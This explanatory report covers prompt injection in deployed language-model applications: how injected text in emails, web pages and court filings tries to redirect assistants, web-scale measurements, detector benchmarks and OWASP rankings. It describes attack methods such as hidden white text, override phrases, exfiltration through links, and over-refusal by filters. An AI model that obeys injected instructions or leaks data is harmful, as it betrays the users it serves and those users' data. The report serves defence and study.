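# Prompt injection and content-policy violations in deployed language-model applications: assessment and response

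## Prompt injection, content policy and the parts of a deployed application

Prompt injection is an attack on applications that rely on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The attacker puts text into the model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction, although neither the developer nor the user authorised it. Companies that offer such applications usually have a content policy, a set of written rules on what the application may produce and what people may use it for. A content-policy violation is any output or use that those rules forbid, whether or not an attacker is involved.

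Prompt injection and content-policy violations can occur in the same incident and are easily mistaken for one problem, but a fix for one may not fix the other. A hasty fix for either can also damage the application's intended behaviour, which is what its developer has specified it should do. This includes answering harmless requests that slightly resemble harmful ones.

### Injection and jailbreak

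The programmer Simon Willison gave the attack its name in September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of the time. A prompt asked for a translation, the passage for translation contained an instruction of its own, and GPT-3 followed the passage. Goodside then added a warning that the passage might contain tricks, and GPT-3 followed the passage again. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and more than a curiosity, since people were already building software that worked by gluing a customer's text onto a ready-made prompt. He proposed the name "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. (A Twitter user had hit on the same phrase that May, but Willison's post spread it.)

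In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing, which is the only case security writers considered at first. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the instruction arrives in content that the application reads, such as an email, a web page or a file of imported code. They demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. The attacker never interacts directly with the application, and the victim is the user, who has done nothing wrong.

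A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce content its makers trained or instructed it to refuse. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people kept confusing the two terms. His test for prompt injection, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether the application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. If it does not, an attack may still target the model's own safety filters, but it is not prompt injection.

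The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" are not used consistently. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish the two but allow that a jailbreak can be one kind of injection, or its goal. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits prompt injection to instructions from a third party, which excludes direct injection by the user. Comparing two companies' figures therefore requires knowing which definition each company uses.

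### One request through an email assistant

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's mailbox and calendar, and the user asks it to summarise a supplier's emails from this week and draft a reply about the delivery date.

The model receives the system prompt before the user's words. It contains the developer's standing instructions, which state what the assistant is for, which tools it has and what it must decline. The developer can review and test every change to this text and record which version was in use when. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat the system prompt as configuration that an outsider may recover, so it should not contain passwords or private data.

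The user's message comes next. A classifier, a program (often a smaller model) that scores text as belonging to some category, can check the message for signs of a jailbreak, and the application can block it. The audit record of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has a yes-or-no field for a jailbreak attempt in a user's prompt. The request about the supplier contains nothing for such a classifier to flag.

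The assistant then searches the mailbox and fetches, say, five messages. These are untrusted content, because neither the developer nor the user wrote them or vouched for them, and anyone who knows the address could have sent one. Any injected instruction enters at this step. According to Collab365's *Microsoft adds email prompt injection protection to Defender*, a preview feature of July 2026 isolates emails that carry malicious instructions for AI systems before they reach the inbox. An application can also screen what it fetches. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that look for malicious instructions in the emails and files that Gemini, Google's assistant, retrieves. Gemini leaves out the items that contain such instructions and answers from the rest, or gives no answer if every item contains them.

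The log at this point is as useful as the filter, because an investigator can use it to trace a strange answer back to a single email. For each resource that Copilot opened, Microsoft records whether the access succeeded, whether a policy restricted it, and whether a detector found an injection in that resource.

The application joins the system prompt, the user's message and the emails into one input and runs the model on it. Google surrounds the retrieved text with reminders to keep to the user's task and to ignore instructions in the content. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends Spotlighting, which marks external text as external. Both measures are meant to make the model less likely to follow instructions in that text, but neither lets the developer verify, for a given request, that the model used the emails only as material to summarize.

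The model's output may be a tool call, which is a structured request to search, save a draft, send a message or delete an event. Engineers call a model that acts through tools an agent. Ordinary program code carries out the request and can also block it. The code can limit the assistant to saving drafts, compare the recipient with the user's contacts, or wait for the user to confirm, as Gemini may do before it deletes a calendar event. It can also log each call with its arguments and the user's approval.

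OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains the value of this checkpoint in terms of sources and sinks. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). The supplier's email is a possible source and "send" is a sink. If the application breaks the connection between them, a successful manipulation achieves little. OpenAI emphasises this control because the most effective attacks now resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on staff, and filters on incoming text do not usually catch them. A 2025 attack that outside researchers reported to the company worked against ChatGPT in half of the test runs. ChatGPT therefore checks when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks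 the transmission and has the agent look for another way to proceed.

The last part is the answer shown to the user. It may contain links and images whose addresses carry private data out of the application. Gemini does not load external images and removes suspicious links. According to Google, this closes the route that the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot used. A classifier can also check the answer against the content policy at this point, and the application can tell the user that it has withheld something.

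The records of all this may be kept in more than one place. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that Microsoft's audit logs contain times, identities and the resources Copilot opened, but that investigators need separate tools to see the text of prompts and answers. They use the list of opened resources to estimate how far the damage could have spread.

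### One row of tokens, and the comparison with SQL

The weak point in the chain is the single input that joins the system prompt, the user's message and the five emails. A language model processes this input as one long sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. It computes from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next, adds a token to the end, and repeats.

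Developers mark the parts with special tags, which divide the row of tokens into roles (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). Each role is supposed to carry a certain authority. The system prompt should outrank the user, and the model should treat a retrieved email, which arrives under a "tool" tag, as information and not as instructions. But the tags are also tokens in the row, so their effect depends on what the model has learned, and no other software enforces it. Ye and colleagues measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that the passage's style affected this representation more than the tag around it did.

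Databases once had what looks like the same problem. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A careless programmer builds a query by joining fixed text that asks for a customer's record to whatever the visitor typed into the name field. If the visitor typed a fragment of SQL, the database receives a single string and runs the fragment as a command. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer puts a placeholder where the name should go and passes the name separately. The database then treats the name only as a value, whatever characters it contains.

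In 2022, Willison hoped for the same arrangement with language models, with one parameter for the instruction and another for the data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a version of GPT-3 with separate fields for the two, and that injection through the data field still worked. Four days after his first post, Willison admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post saying that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

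In December 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's adviser on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that comparing the two attacks does harm. Its author, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, had noticed that security staff with a background in web applications assume the attacks are alike and so choose the wrong defences. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. Parameterised queries enforce this distinction, but a language model has no such distinction to enforce because it only predicts the next token. David C describes detecting attacks, training the model to put instructions first and marking the data as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection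 may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

David C would rather have developers think of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack themselves. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so he wants developers to limit what the system can do once the model has been confused. He recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, while the assistant reads the supplier's mail, it may do only what the user would let a stranger do, so it can't send messages from the user's account. David C also wants developers to log tool calls and watch for failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several tries.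 If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

The argument's premise about tokens is a fact about how present models work, and the measurements by Ye and colleagues fit it well. The step from there to "never" is less certain, and David C hedges it himself. Nothing in next-token prediction rules out a model that learns to respect the tags so reliably that the exceptions hardly matter. Still, training leaves some failure rate, without the guarantee that a parameterised query gives, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one failure. We think that is reason enough to put the separation into ordinary code around the model, as David C advises, whatever the prospects for better training.

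### With and without an attacker

An application can fail because of an attack or without one, and in either case its output may or may not violate the content policy. Both examples in the upper row are injections.

| | Policy violation | No policy violation |
|---|---|---|
| With an attacker | A recruitment start-up's Twitter bot posts a threat against the president after a user injects an instruction (2022) | A job applicant hides text in a CV, and the screening model recommends an interview |
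| Without an attacker | Bing Chat produces unsettling replies shortly after its launch (2023) | A filter mistakes a supplier's ordinary email for an attack and withholds the summary |

David C's hypothetical CV shows why a content filter is no defence against injection as such. The output is a polite recommendation to interview someone, which no list of prohibited subjects would catch. Preventing it requires examining where the instruction came from and what the screening system may decide without a human. A content filter could have blocked the threat from the Twitter bot that Willison describes, but the bot would have remained open to injections with milder results. One user had already got it to reveal its own instructions.

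Greshake and colleagues report that Bing Chat's replies raised public concern without any adversarial prompting, and that Microsoft responded by limiting users' conversations with the chatbot. They do not identify a written rule that the replies broke, so the example does not fit its cell exactly. Microsoft's response fits well enough, because when the fault lies in the model's own behaviour there is no attacker to block, and the operator has to change the model, its instructions or the conditions of use.

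In the remaining cell, the input was harmless and the output would have been too, so the safeguard itself caused the failure. This is over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a request that the policy allows, and more blocking makes it worse. Microsoft lists false alarms among the drawbacks of layered defences, along with delay and computing expense.

Jailbreaks belong in the upper left, but the response to them can differ because the attacker is the user. The operator can warn that user or close the account, whereas after an indirect injection the account belongs to the victim. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* rates indirect attacks as the greater risk because they can give an outsider access to privileged information.

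How often a classifier misses attacks or violations and how often it flags harmless items depend partly on its threshold, the score above which it blocks an item or raises an alert. Recall is the share of attacks or violations it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks or violations. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items. Where attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate can mean that most alerts are false.

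### What an operator can change

Before choosing a repair, someone has to triage alerts and reports, which means sorting them by kind of failure, severity and urgency. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google's staff triage each new vulnerability. They reproduce it, check whether it duplicates a known one, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. The reports come from Google's own testers, automated attacks, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public disclosures. The owner then has roughly six kinds of response.

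| Response | Usual speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Block a known item or pattern | Fastest, by a configuration change | That item or pattern only |
| Remove a permission | Fast, where the permission is a setting | Every attack that needs the permission, and every legitimate task that needs it |
| Edit the system prompt | Quick to write, slower to test | Every conversation under that prompt |
| Change a classifier | Quick for a threshold, slower for retraining | Everything the classifier scores |
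| Roll back to an earlier version | Fast, if the earlier version is ready to run | Everything that changed since, improvements included |
| Retrain the model | Slowest | Every application that adopts the new model |

Published figures for how long fixes take are hard to find. Gavish gives no times but ranks configuration changes, such as a rule that removes text matching a pattern, as faster than any retraining. These changes have a narrower reach, however. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A pattern block is therefore a temporary measure until a better fix is ready.

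Google responds to a new attack by generating synthetic variants of it, then retraining its classifiers on some variants and testing the classifiers on others held out from training. It also revises the instructions of defences that are themselves language models, and trains Gemini to disregard commands inside retrieved content. This training has the broadest effect because it changes the model's behaviour even where no filter recognises the attack, but it does not guarantee protection. Google DeepMind (2025) concedes that determined attackers might find new weaknesses, and describes its aim as making attacks harder and more expensive.

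Unlike all of these measures, removing a permission works without recognising the attack. An assistant that cannot send mail will not send any, whatever the injected text says. The user loses a function, so this is a good emergency measure but sometimes an unacceptable permanent one. Rollback can undo a fault that a recent update introduced, but it does not help if the earlier model was open to the same injection. Changing the model version also leaves in place anything an attack added to the assistant's stored memory, so Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include removing or quarantining memory entries among the possible repairs.

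Google tests a repair by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other programs twice, with the new defence on and with it off. Gavish says that training has lowered the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but publishes no figures for either claim. A defence that blocked every email would pass the attack test, so Gemini's efficiency at routine work needs a separate test on ordinary requests.

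## Google's search of the public web for injected instructions

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, for which its threat intelligence staff searched the public web for injected instructions that people had already put there. Laboratory demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how many web pages contain injected instructions, which anyone running an application that reads those pages would like to know.

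A search like this finds attempts. An attempt succeeds only when a model reads the page and follows the instruction, and it does harm only when somebody loses something as a result, such as private data, money or files. There is less evidence of successful attacks than of attempts, and less still of harm, and press coverage has not always distinguished between them. AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, but Google had only found instructions on pages, and its study contains no case of a hijacked agent.

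### Matching, classifying and reading

Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Most are static pages, such as blogs and forums, including their comments. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, so the search left out most social media, including LinkedIn, Facebook and X. Google knew of injections on social media and plans to study them separately. The archive also excludes private email, so the results don't cover injections that an email assistant might find in a mailbox.

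A program first searched for well-known injection phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then classified the intent of each suspicious passage and assessed whether it was part of the page's narrative. Finally, people reviewed the results.

Google needed the second and third stages because most of the first matches were harmless. Articles that warn about prompt injection usually include an example, as do research papers and teaching material. The example has the same words as a real attack, so a program that only compares text cannot tell the two apart.

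Google does not give the share of false matches in its search, but a study of the same archive does for its own. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections, so phrase matching alone had a precision of 43%. The matches came from 999 hosts (a host is roughly one website), and only 285 hosts, or 29%, had a confirmed injection.

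Two reviewers judged whether each text worked as an instruction to a model or merely described or quoted one. They divided the candidates between them, labelled groups of similar matches together, and cross-checked 200 entries from each share. They accepted phrases in HTTP headers, which are lines that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers do not display, without further review. That seems safe because people don't use headers to publish tutorials, which might only quote an instruction.

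Phrase matching also misses any injection with unfamiliar wording. Khodayari and colleagues add that their search could not detect instructions inside images, missed many in other languages, and would miss sites that show their injections only to AI agents. They therefore present their count as a lower bound.

### Who writes the instructions, and why

Some of the injected instructions that Google found were jokes, such as invisible text on one page meant to make AI assistants change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include context they thought readers needed. Google regards this as benign, although the same method could spread misinformation or send readers to another site. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over their competitors, and one of their instructions seemed to come from an automated search-engine optimisation tool. Other site owners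 asked AI agents to stay away, and one tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste the agents' resources.

Google classed two further kinds of injection as malicious. A small number were meant to steal data, and the example Google shows is a site owner's experiment. Others contained commands to delete the files on the machine of anyone using an AI assistant, but Google thought these unlikely to succeed. Security researchers had published much better methods of stealing data in 2025, but Google did not find significant numbers of attacks using them. It concluded that the attackers were not very sophisticated. However, a careful attacker would avoid well-known phrases, so Google's search finds crude attempts more easily than good ones.

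Google gives no counts for its categories, but Khodayari and colleagues give counts for a larger collection of 15,387 injections. They found about 3,300 of these through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan for servers connected to the internet. One injection can have several objectives.

| Objective | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
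| Protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Most hosts have both disruptive injections, which Khodayari and colleagues call offensive, and protective ones, which they call defensive. The collection covers only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of them must have both. This suggests that many of the disruptive texts come from site owners who want to spoil their pages for scrapers, the programs that collect web content in bulk. The Common Crawl cases support this too, since site operators placed 80.6% of those injections. Another 17.6% came from people who post material on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% came from user comments.

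Some of these may not be attacks. A notice that forbids AI companies to train on a page can meet the definition of an injection, but its author is asserting a right over their own page, not trying to rob a stranger. A count that includes such notices measures disputes over scraping at least as much as crime.

The injections vary more in purpose than in form. In 99% of them, the author directly orders the model to replace its current task, and 43% also contain language typical of jailbreaks. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the collection, so a filter for the most common ones would catch most current injections, at least until their authors reworded them. Human visitors would not see about 87% of the injections, mainly because they are in headers, comments and other parts of a page that browsers do not display.

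### A 32% rise from an unstated base

Google repeated its scan on several snapshots and reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not give the number of pages for either month.

A 32% rise in malicious pages could be noise or a solid trend, depending on how many were found. A rise from 25 pages to 33 is 32%, and so is a rise from 2,500 to 3,300. If malicious pages appeared independently of one another, chance would make the difference between two such counts vary by roughly the square root of their sum. That is about 8 pages in the first case, which is the entire rise, and about 76 pages in the second, which is less than a tenth of the rise of 800.

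Malicious pages probably do not appear independently of one another. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 1,463 pages that belonged to only two hosts. If malicious text clusters in the same way, a single site owner could cause a large percentage rise by editing one page design. Common Crawl's snapshots also range from two to three billion pages, so a larger snapshot in February could contain a third more malicious pages without any change in their share of the web. Google does not state whether it corrected for snapshot size.

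The result is still some evidence that malicious text is increasing, if the patterns and the classifier stayed the same between snapshots. It is weak evidence of how fast, and it doesn't show how common such text is or whether any of it worked. Google also expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, but it bases this forecast largely on a sensible argument about incentives that doesn't depend on the 32% increase. AI systems can now do more, so they are more valuable targets, and attackers have begun to use agents of their own, which makes attacks cheaper.

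To study change over time, Khodayari and colleagues took the Common Crawl pages that had injections in October 2025 and retrieved older copies from the Internet Archive. Of the copies they could retrieve, 93% already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures are consistent with steady growth but cannot establish it, because the sample excludes pages whose owners had removed their injections before October. Owners do remove injections, and when the researchers opened live pages in January 2026, about 34% of those in ordinary page elements had gone, in some cases because a job listing had closed.

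Security vendors have also reported injections on the web. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of real-world attacks in the same week as Google. Khodayari and colleagues report that Palo Alto Networks, also a security company, had described disguised and changing injections in its internet telemetry. Vendors can see attacks that an archive of static pages misses, but they also sell protection against those attacks, and a list of cases from their sensors does not show how many harmless pages the sensors passed.

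### Eight pages in a million

The Common Crawl results can be used to estimate prevalence because Khodayari and colleagues did not choose those pages for their wording. They examined 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about one host in 87,000, or eight pages in a million. At that page rate, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand would raise over a hundred false alarms for each real injection. Khodayari and colleagues call injection on web pages "widespread", which is hard to reconcile with these figures even if they are a lower bound.

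Pages with injected instructions are most concentrated among sites ranked between 100,000th and 1,000,000th in popularity, and the 10,000 most popular sites have lower rates. Rates are high for job listings, shopping and web hosting, even among some of the more popular sites, and low for banking and air travel. An agent that compares products or looks for job openings probably encounters more injections than these averages suggest.

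To test whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 distinct injections, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs, and checked every answer by hand. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

When the researchers reduced a page to plain text, the models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs, and the smaller models in 8.0%. When the page kept its HTML code, the overall rate was 1.1%. The rate was probably lower with HTML because the code shows the model that a passage is hidden or in a comment, whereas in plain text the passage looks like any other sentence. But some models could not process such long inputs, and 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in an error, so part of the difference comes from runs that produced no summary.

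Closed commercial models, such as GPT, followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs. They pointed it out in about a quarter of runs, far more often than the small models did. In six cases across the whole test, a model pointed out the injection but followed it anyway, for instance by answering in German.

An answer in German counts as a success in this test, though it does little harm. The models had no tools to misuse, so the experiment measured how often attempts succeed but not how often successes lead to harm. It also left out the system prompts and safeguards of real applications, which could raise or lower the rate. The 1.6% rate describes the texts that people currently leave on web pages. A skilled attacker can succeed far more often, as in the 2025 attack on ChatGPT, which worked half the time.

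Together, the two rates roughly indicate exposure. An assistant that read a thousand random pages a day would encounter an injection about once every four months. A service that read a billion pages a day would encounter about 8,000 and, at a rate of 1.6%, follow about 125 of them. These figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude, because real agents do not read pages at random and the test counted each distinct injection once, however common it was. Even so, they show why a large provider has to deal with injections that an individual user may never notice.

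### White text in a Connecticut court file

Injections also appear in documents that a scan of the public web would not reach. On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff representing himself in *Elliot v. New York Bariatric Group* filed a motion containing hidden text in the Connecticut Superior Court. According to the law firm Ifrah Law, Judge Walter M. Spader noticed the text while reviewing the filing, and the case appears to be the first confirmed injection aimed at an American court. The court explained, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that two of the plaintiff's filings seemed to have extra white space. The space contained tiny white type in which the plaintiff told any AI system reviewing the document to side with him and to treat an earlier ruling by a clerk as a mistake.

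The discovery came from the judge noticing that a page looked odd, not from a classifier. The method of concealment was ordinary, though. Text in nearly the same colour as its background was the most common trick that Khodayari and colleagues found in displayed page elements, with 2,397 cases.

Berman (2026) recounts in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* that the plaintiff's later conduct counted heavily against him. After the court warned him about concealing text and ordered him to explain himself, he hid text in two more filings, the second on the morning of the hearing. He said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke, but the court did not believe him.

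Connecticut already had a rule requiring people to verify what AI tools produce for their court filings, but it does not cover a person who plants instructions for somebody else's tool. The court therefore relied on its inherent authority over its own proceedings and compared the hidden text to a communication with the judge that the other side cannot see. On 6 August it withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically and made him file on paper. He may continue his case, and he may still use AI to prepare his documents if he checks the results.

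The court uses AI for some tasks, including translation, but not to review filings, so the injection affected no ruling. The judge wrote, "The wrong lies in the attempt." A lawyer can reasonably treat the attempt as complete misconduct, while a security analyst should record that it reached no model. Incident records do not always make this distinction clear. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes the case as *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), so anyone who counted every entry in such a monitor as actual harm would overcount.

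### First by vote, outside the top ten by incidents

The best-known ranking of these risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. In August 2026, it published a new edition of its list of the ten most critical risks for applications that use large language models (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection came first for the third time running. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone.

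Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. This time OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail, according to the security company ReversingLabs. The practitioners' vote still makes up three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents one-quarter, so first place mainly reflects what practitioners fear. If each part were scored from 0 to 10, for example, a risk with 10 from the voters and 0 from the incidents would get 7.5, ahead of a risk with 7 from the voters and 8 from the incidents.

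OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". It argues that because security teams work hard against injection, fewer clean cases reach a public database, so the count understates the danger. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security vendor Invicti, goes further and treats the low count as proof that the defences work.

The low number of recorded incidents could mean that defences are good, as OWASP suggests, but it could also mean that few capable attackers have tried, or that victims did not notice or kept quiet. Google's scan gives some support to the idea that few capable attackers have tried, at least on the public web. The way incidents are classified may also affect the count. When an injected instruction makes an agent leak a file, an analyst could plausibly file the case under injection, disclosure of sensitive information, or excessive agency, which means giving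 a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task requires. Operators could test OWASP's explanation by publishing how many attempts they block, since blocked attempts rarely become public incidents.

The incident record is also an imperfect measure of harm. Vulnerability databases list flaws, many of which researchers find before anyone exploits them. A demonstrated attack on a real product, such as the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is stronger evidence of danger than an injected instruction on a web page, but it may not have harmed anyone.

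Misinformation had the opposite gap, with practitioners voting it near the bottom although it ranked near the top in the incident record. It finished seventh. The voters may have been thinking of chatbots that mislead a reader, but a wrong answer inside an agent can now lead directly to a wrong action, even without an attacker.

The claim that injection is the leading risk is false on OWASP's own data if "leading risk" means the most frequent cause of recorded incidents. It is easier to defend as a judgement about what could happen when a model with wide permissions reads untrusted content. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and in OWASP's announcement Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, called it the risk on which expert opinion and recorded incidents match most clearly. OWASP's main advice, like David C's, is to limit what a model can reach if an injection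 succeeds. An operator can follow that advice without knowing how often injection succeeds, because the same limits reduce the damage from a model's own mistakes.

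## A 2026 test of injection detectors at production thresholds

An operator needs a detector to learn that someone has attempted an injection, or which email to delete, because limits on what a model can reach don't provide that information. Detectors with published scores above 95% are easy to find. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested whether such scores hold under two conditions of real use. Production traffic differs from a detector's training data, and nearly all of it is harmless, so a usable detector must flag only a very small share of harmless inputs.

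### A thousand familiar prompts and three new collections

Akinrele and Gowda built a pool of 992 prompts from three public collections. AdvBench supplied harmful requests, JailbreakBench supplied harmful and harmless requests on similar subjects, and the Deepset collection supplied injections. They used 694 prompts for training, 149 for setting thresholds and 149 for testing on familiar data. Attacks made up 504 of the training prompts, leaving only 190 harmless examples. They repeated the procedure with three random splits of the pool and averaged the results.

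Three other collections represented new traffic and were not used for training or setting thresholds. The first combines 384 harmful requests from HarmBench with 384 everyday instructions from Alpaca. A harmful request can violate a content policy without being an injection, so this collection partly tests something other than injection detection. The second combines 339 injections with 339 prompts from NotInject, which are harmless but contain words typical of attacks. The third, Qualifire, is a more conventional injection benchmark with 1,993 attacks and 1,993 harmless prompts.

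The simplest detector counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to rare ones, and learns which ones indicate an attack. Another is a small classifier trained on the output of an embedding model, which turns a prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are fine-tuned text classifiers. Each starts as a fairly small language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. The researchers then train it on labelled prompts, adjusting its weights until it scores attacks high and harmless prompts low. Such a classifier can use context that a word count misses, but its score comes without an explanation.

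Akinrele and Gowda also wrote rules that add points when a prompt tries to override earlier instructions, imitates a system message, assigns the model a new role or disguises its content. The rules subtract points for some harmless contexts, such as a discussion of prompt injection. In one version of the detector, a small classifier combines these points with RoBERTa's score.

For comparison, the researchers tested LLM Guard, a toolkit whose injection scanner is a DeBERTa model that the company ProtectAI had fine-tuned. They did not retrain the model.

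For each detector, the researchers chose the threshold with the best macro-F1 on the 149 validation prompts and kept it for every test. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for attacks with the F1 for harmless prompts. They also calculated the recall each detector would have with its threshold set to give a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, 5% or 10% on a given test. That calculation overstates how well every detector would perform in deployment, because it sets the threshold using the test's own labels, and operators don't have labels for future traffic.

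### The best detector on one collection was the worst on others

The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | Familiar data | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 62% | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| Embeddings | 71% | 41% | 10% | 24% |
| RoBERTa | 96% | 58% | 35% | 31% |
| DeBERTa | 94% | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| RoBERTa with rules | 96% | 59% | 44% | 31% |
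| LLM Guard | 27% | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

LLM Guard has the highest recall of the six detectors on Qualifire and the lowest on every other dataset. On the NotInject collection, it caught about one attack in 339. A buyer who tested it only on conventional injections would think it the best choice, even though testing it on harmless prompts with suspicious wording would lead them to reject it.

Recall is much lower at a false-positive rate of 1%. DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks in the familiar data, about a third in HarmBench and NotInject, and 10% in Qualifire. Its results also depended on which prompts it was trained on. At the 5% false-positive rate, its recall on NotInject had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across three training runs that used the same pool of prompts.

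The 1% figure for familiar data deserves little trust. That test has only 40 harmless prompts, so one false alarm would make the rate 2.5%, and "1%" can only mean there were none. A detector whose true rate is 7% would raise no false alarms on 40 harmless prompts about one time in twenty.

At the frozen thresholds, DeBERTa caught an estimated 99% of the attacks in Qualifire but also flagged about 64% of the harmless prompts. This estimate comes from its published accuracy of 67% and macro-F1 of 0.64. Because Qualifire has equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, only two combinations of recall and false-positive rate fit those figures, and DeBERTa's low recall at strict thresholds rules out the other one. The estimate is rough because the figures are averages over three runs, but RoBERTa's figures give nearly the same answer. On familiar data, the threshold that flagged most harmless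 Qualifire prompts had produced only about eight errors in 149.

### Why a ranking on familiar data may not hold

A detector learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless prompts in its training data, which may not be what makes a prompt an attack. When Akinrele and Gowda added markers for phrases typical of attacks to the word-count detector, its macro-F1 on familiar data rose from 0.60 to 0.64, so a developer who tested only on that data would have kept the change. But on the NotInject collection, the markers cut the detector's recall at a 5% false-positive rate from 54% to 5%, because harmless prompts there contain the same phrases.

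New traffic also shifts the detector's scores. Nearly all harmless prompts in one collection may score below a threshold of, say, 0.7, while most of those in another score above it. The detector may still rank attacks above harmless prompts fairly well, but the fixed threshold no longer separates the two properly.

Akinrele and Gowda attribute the low recall at strict thresholds largely to poor calibration, meaning that a detector's scores do not match real probabilities. They suggest temperature scaling, a standard way of rescaling scores, but did not test it. Rescaling could help correct a badly placed threshold if the operator has labelled examples of the new traffic. It cannot raise the recall figures in the table, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, which temperature scaling leaves unchanged. Raising those figures requires a detector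 that ranks injections above harmless prompts more reliably, which probably requires more varied harmless examples.

The study uses standalone prompts rather than emails or web pages inside a working application, so its percentages do not apply directly to an email assistant. Its advice to test detectors on several kinds of unfamiliar text is still relevant. An operator could start with a few thousand ordinary inputs from its own users, which no public benchmark contains.

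### A classifier on the model's internal activations

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detects injections by using a chat model's knowledge of what an instruction looks like, which the model learned when it was trained to follow instructions. A fine-tuned classifier has to learn this from labelled examples.

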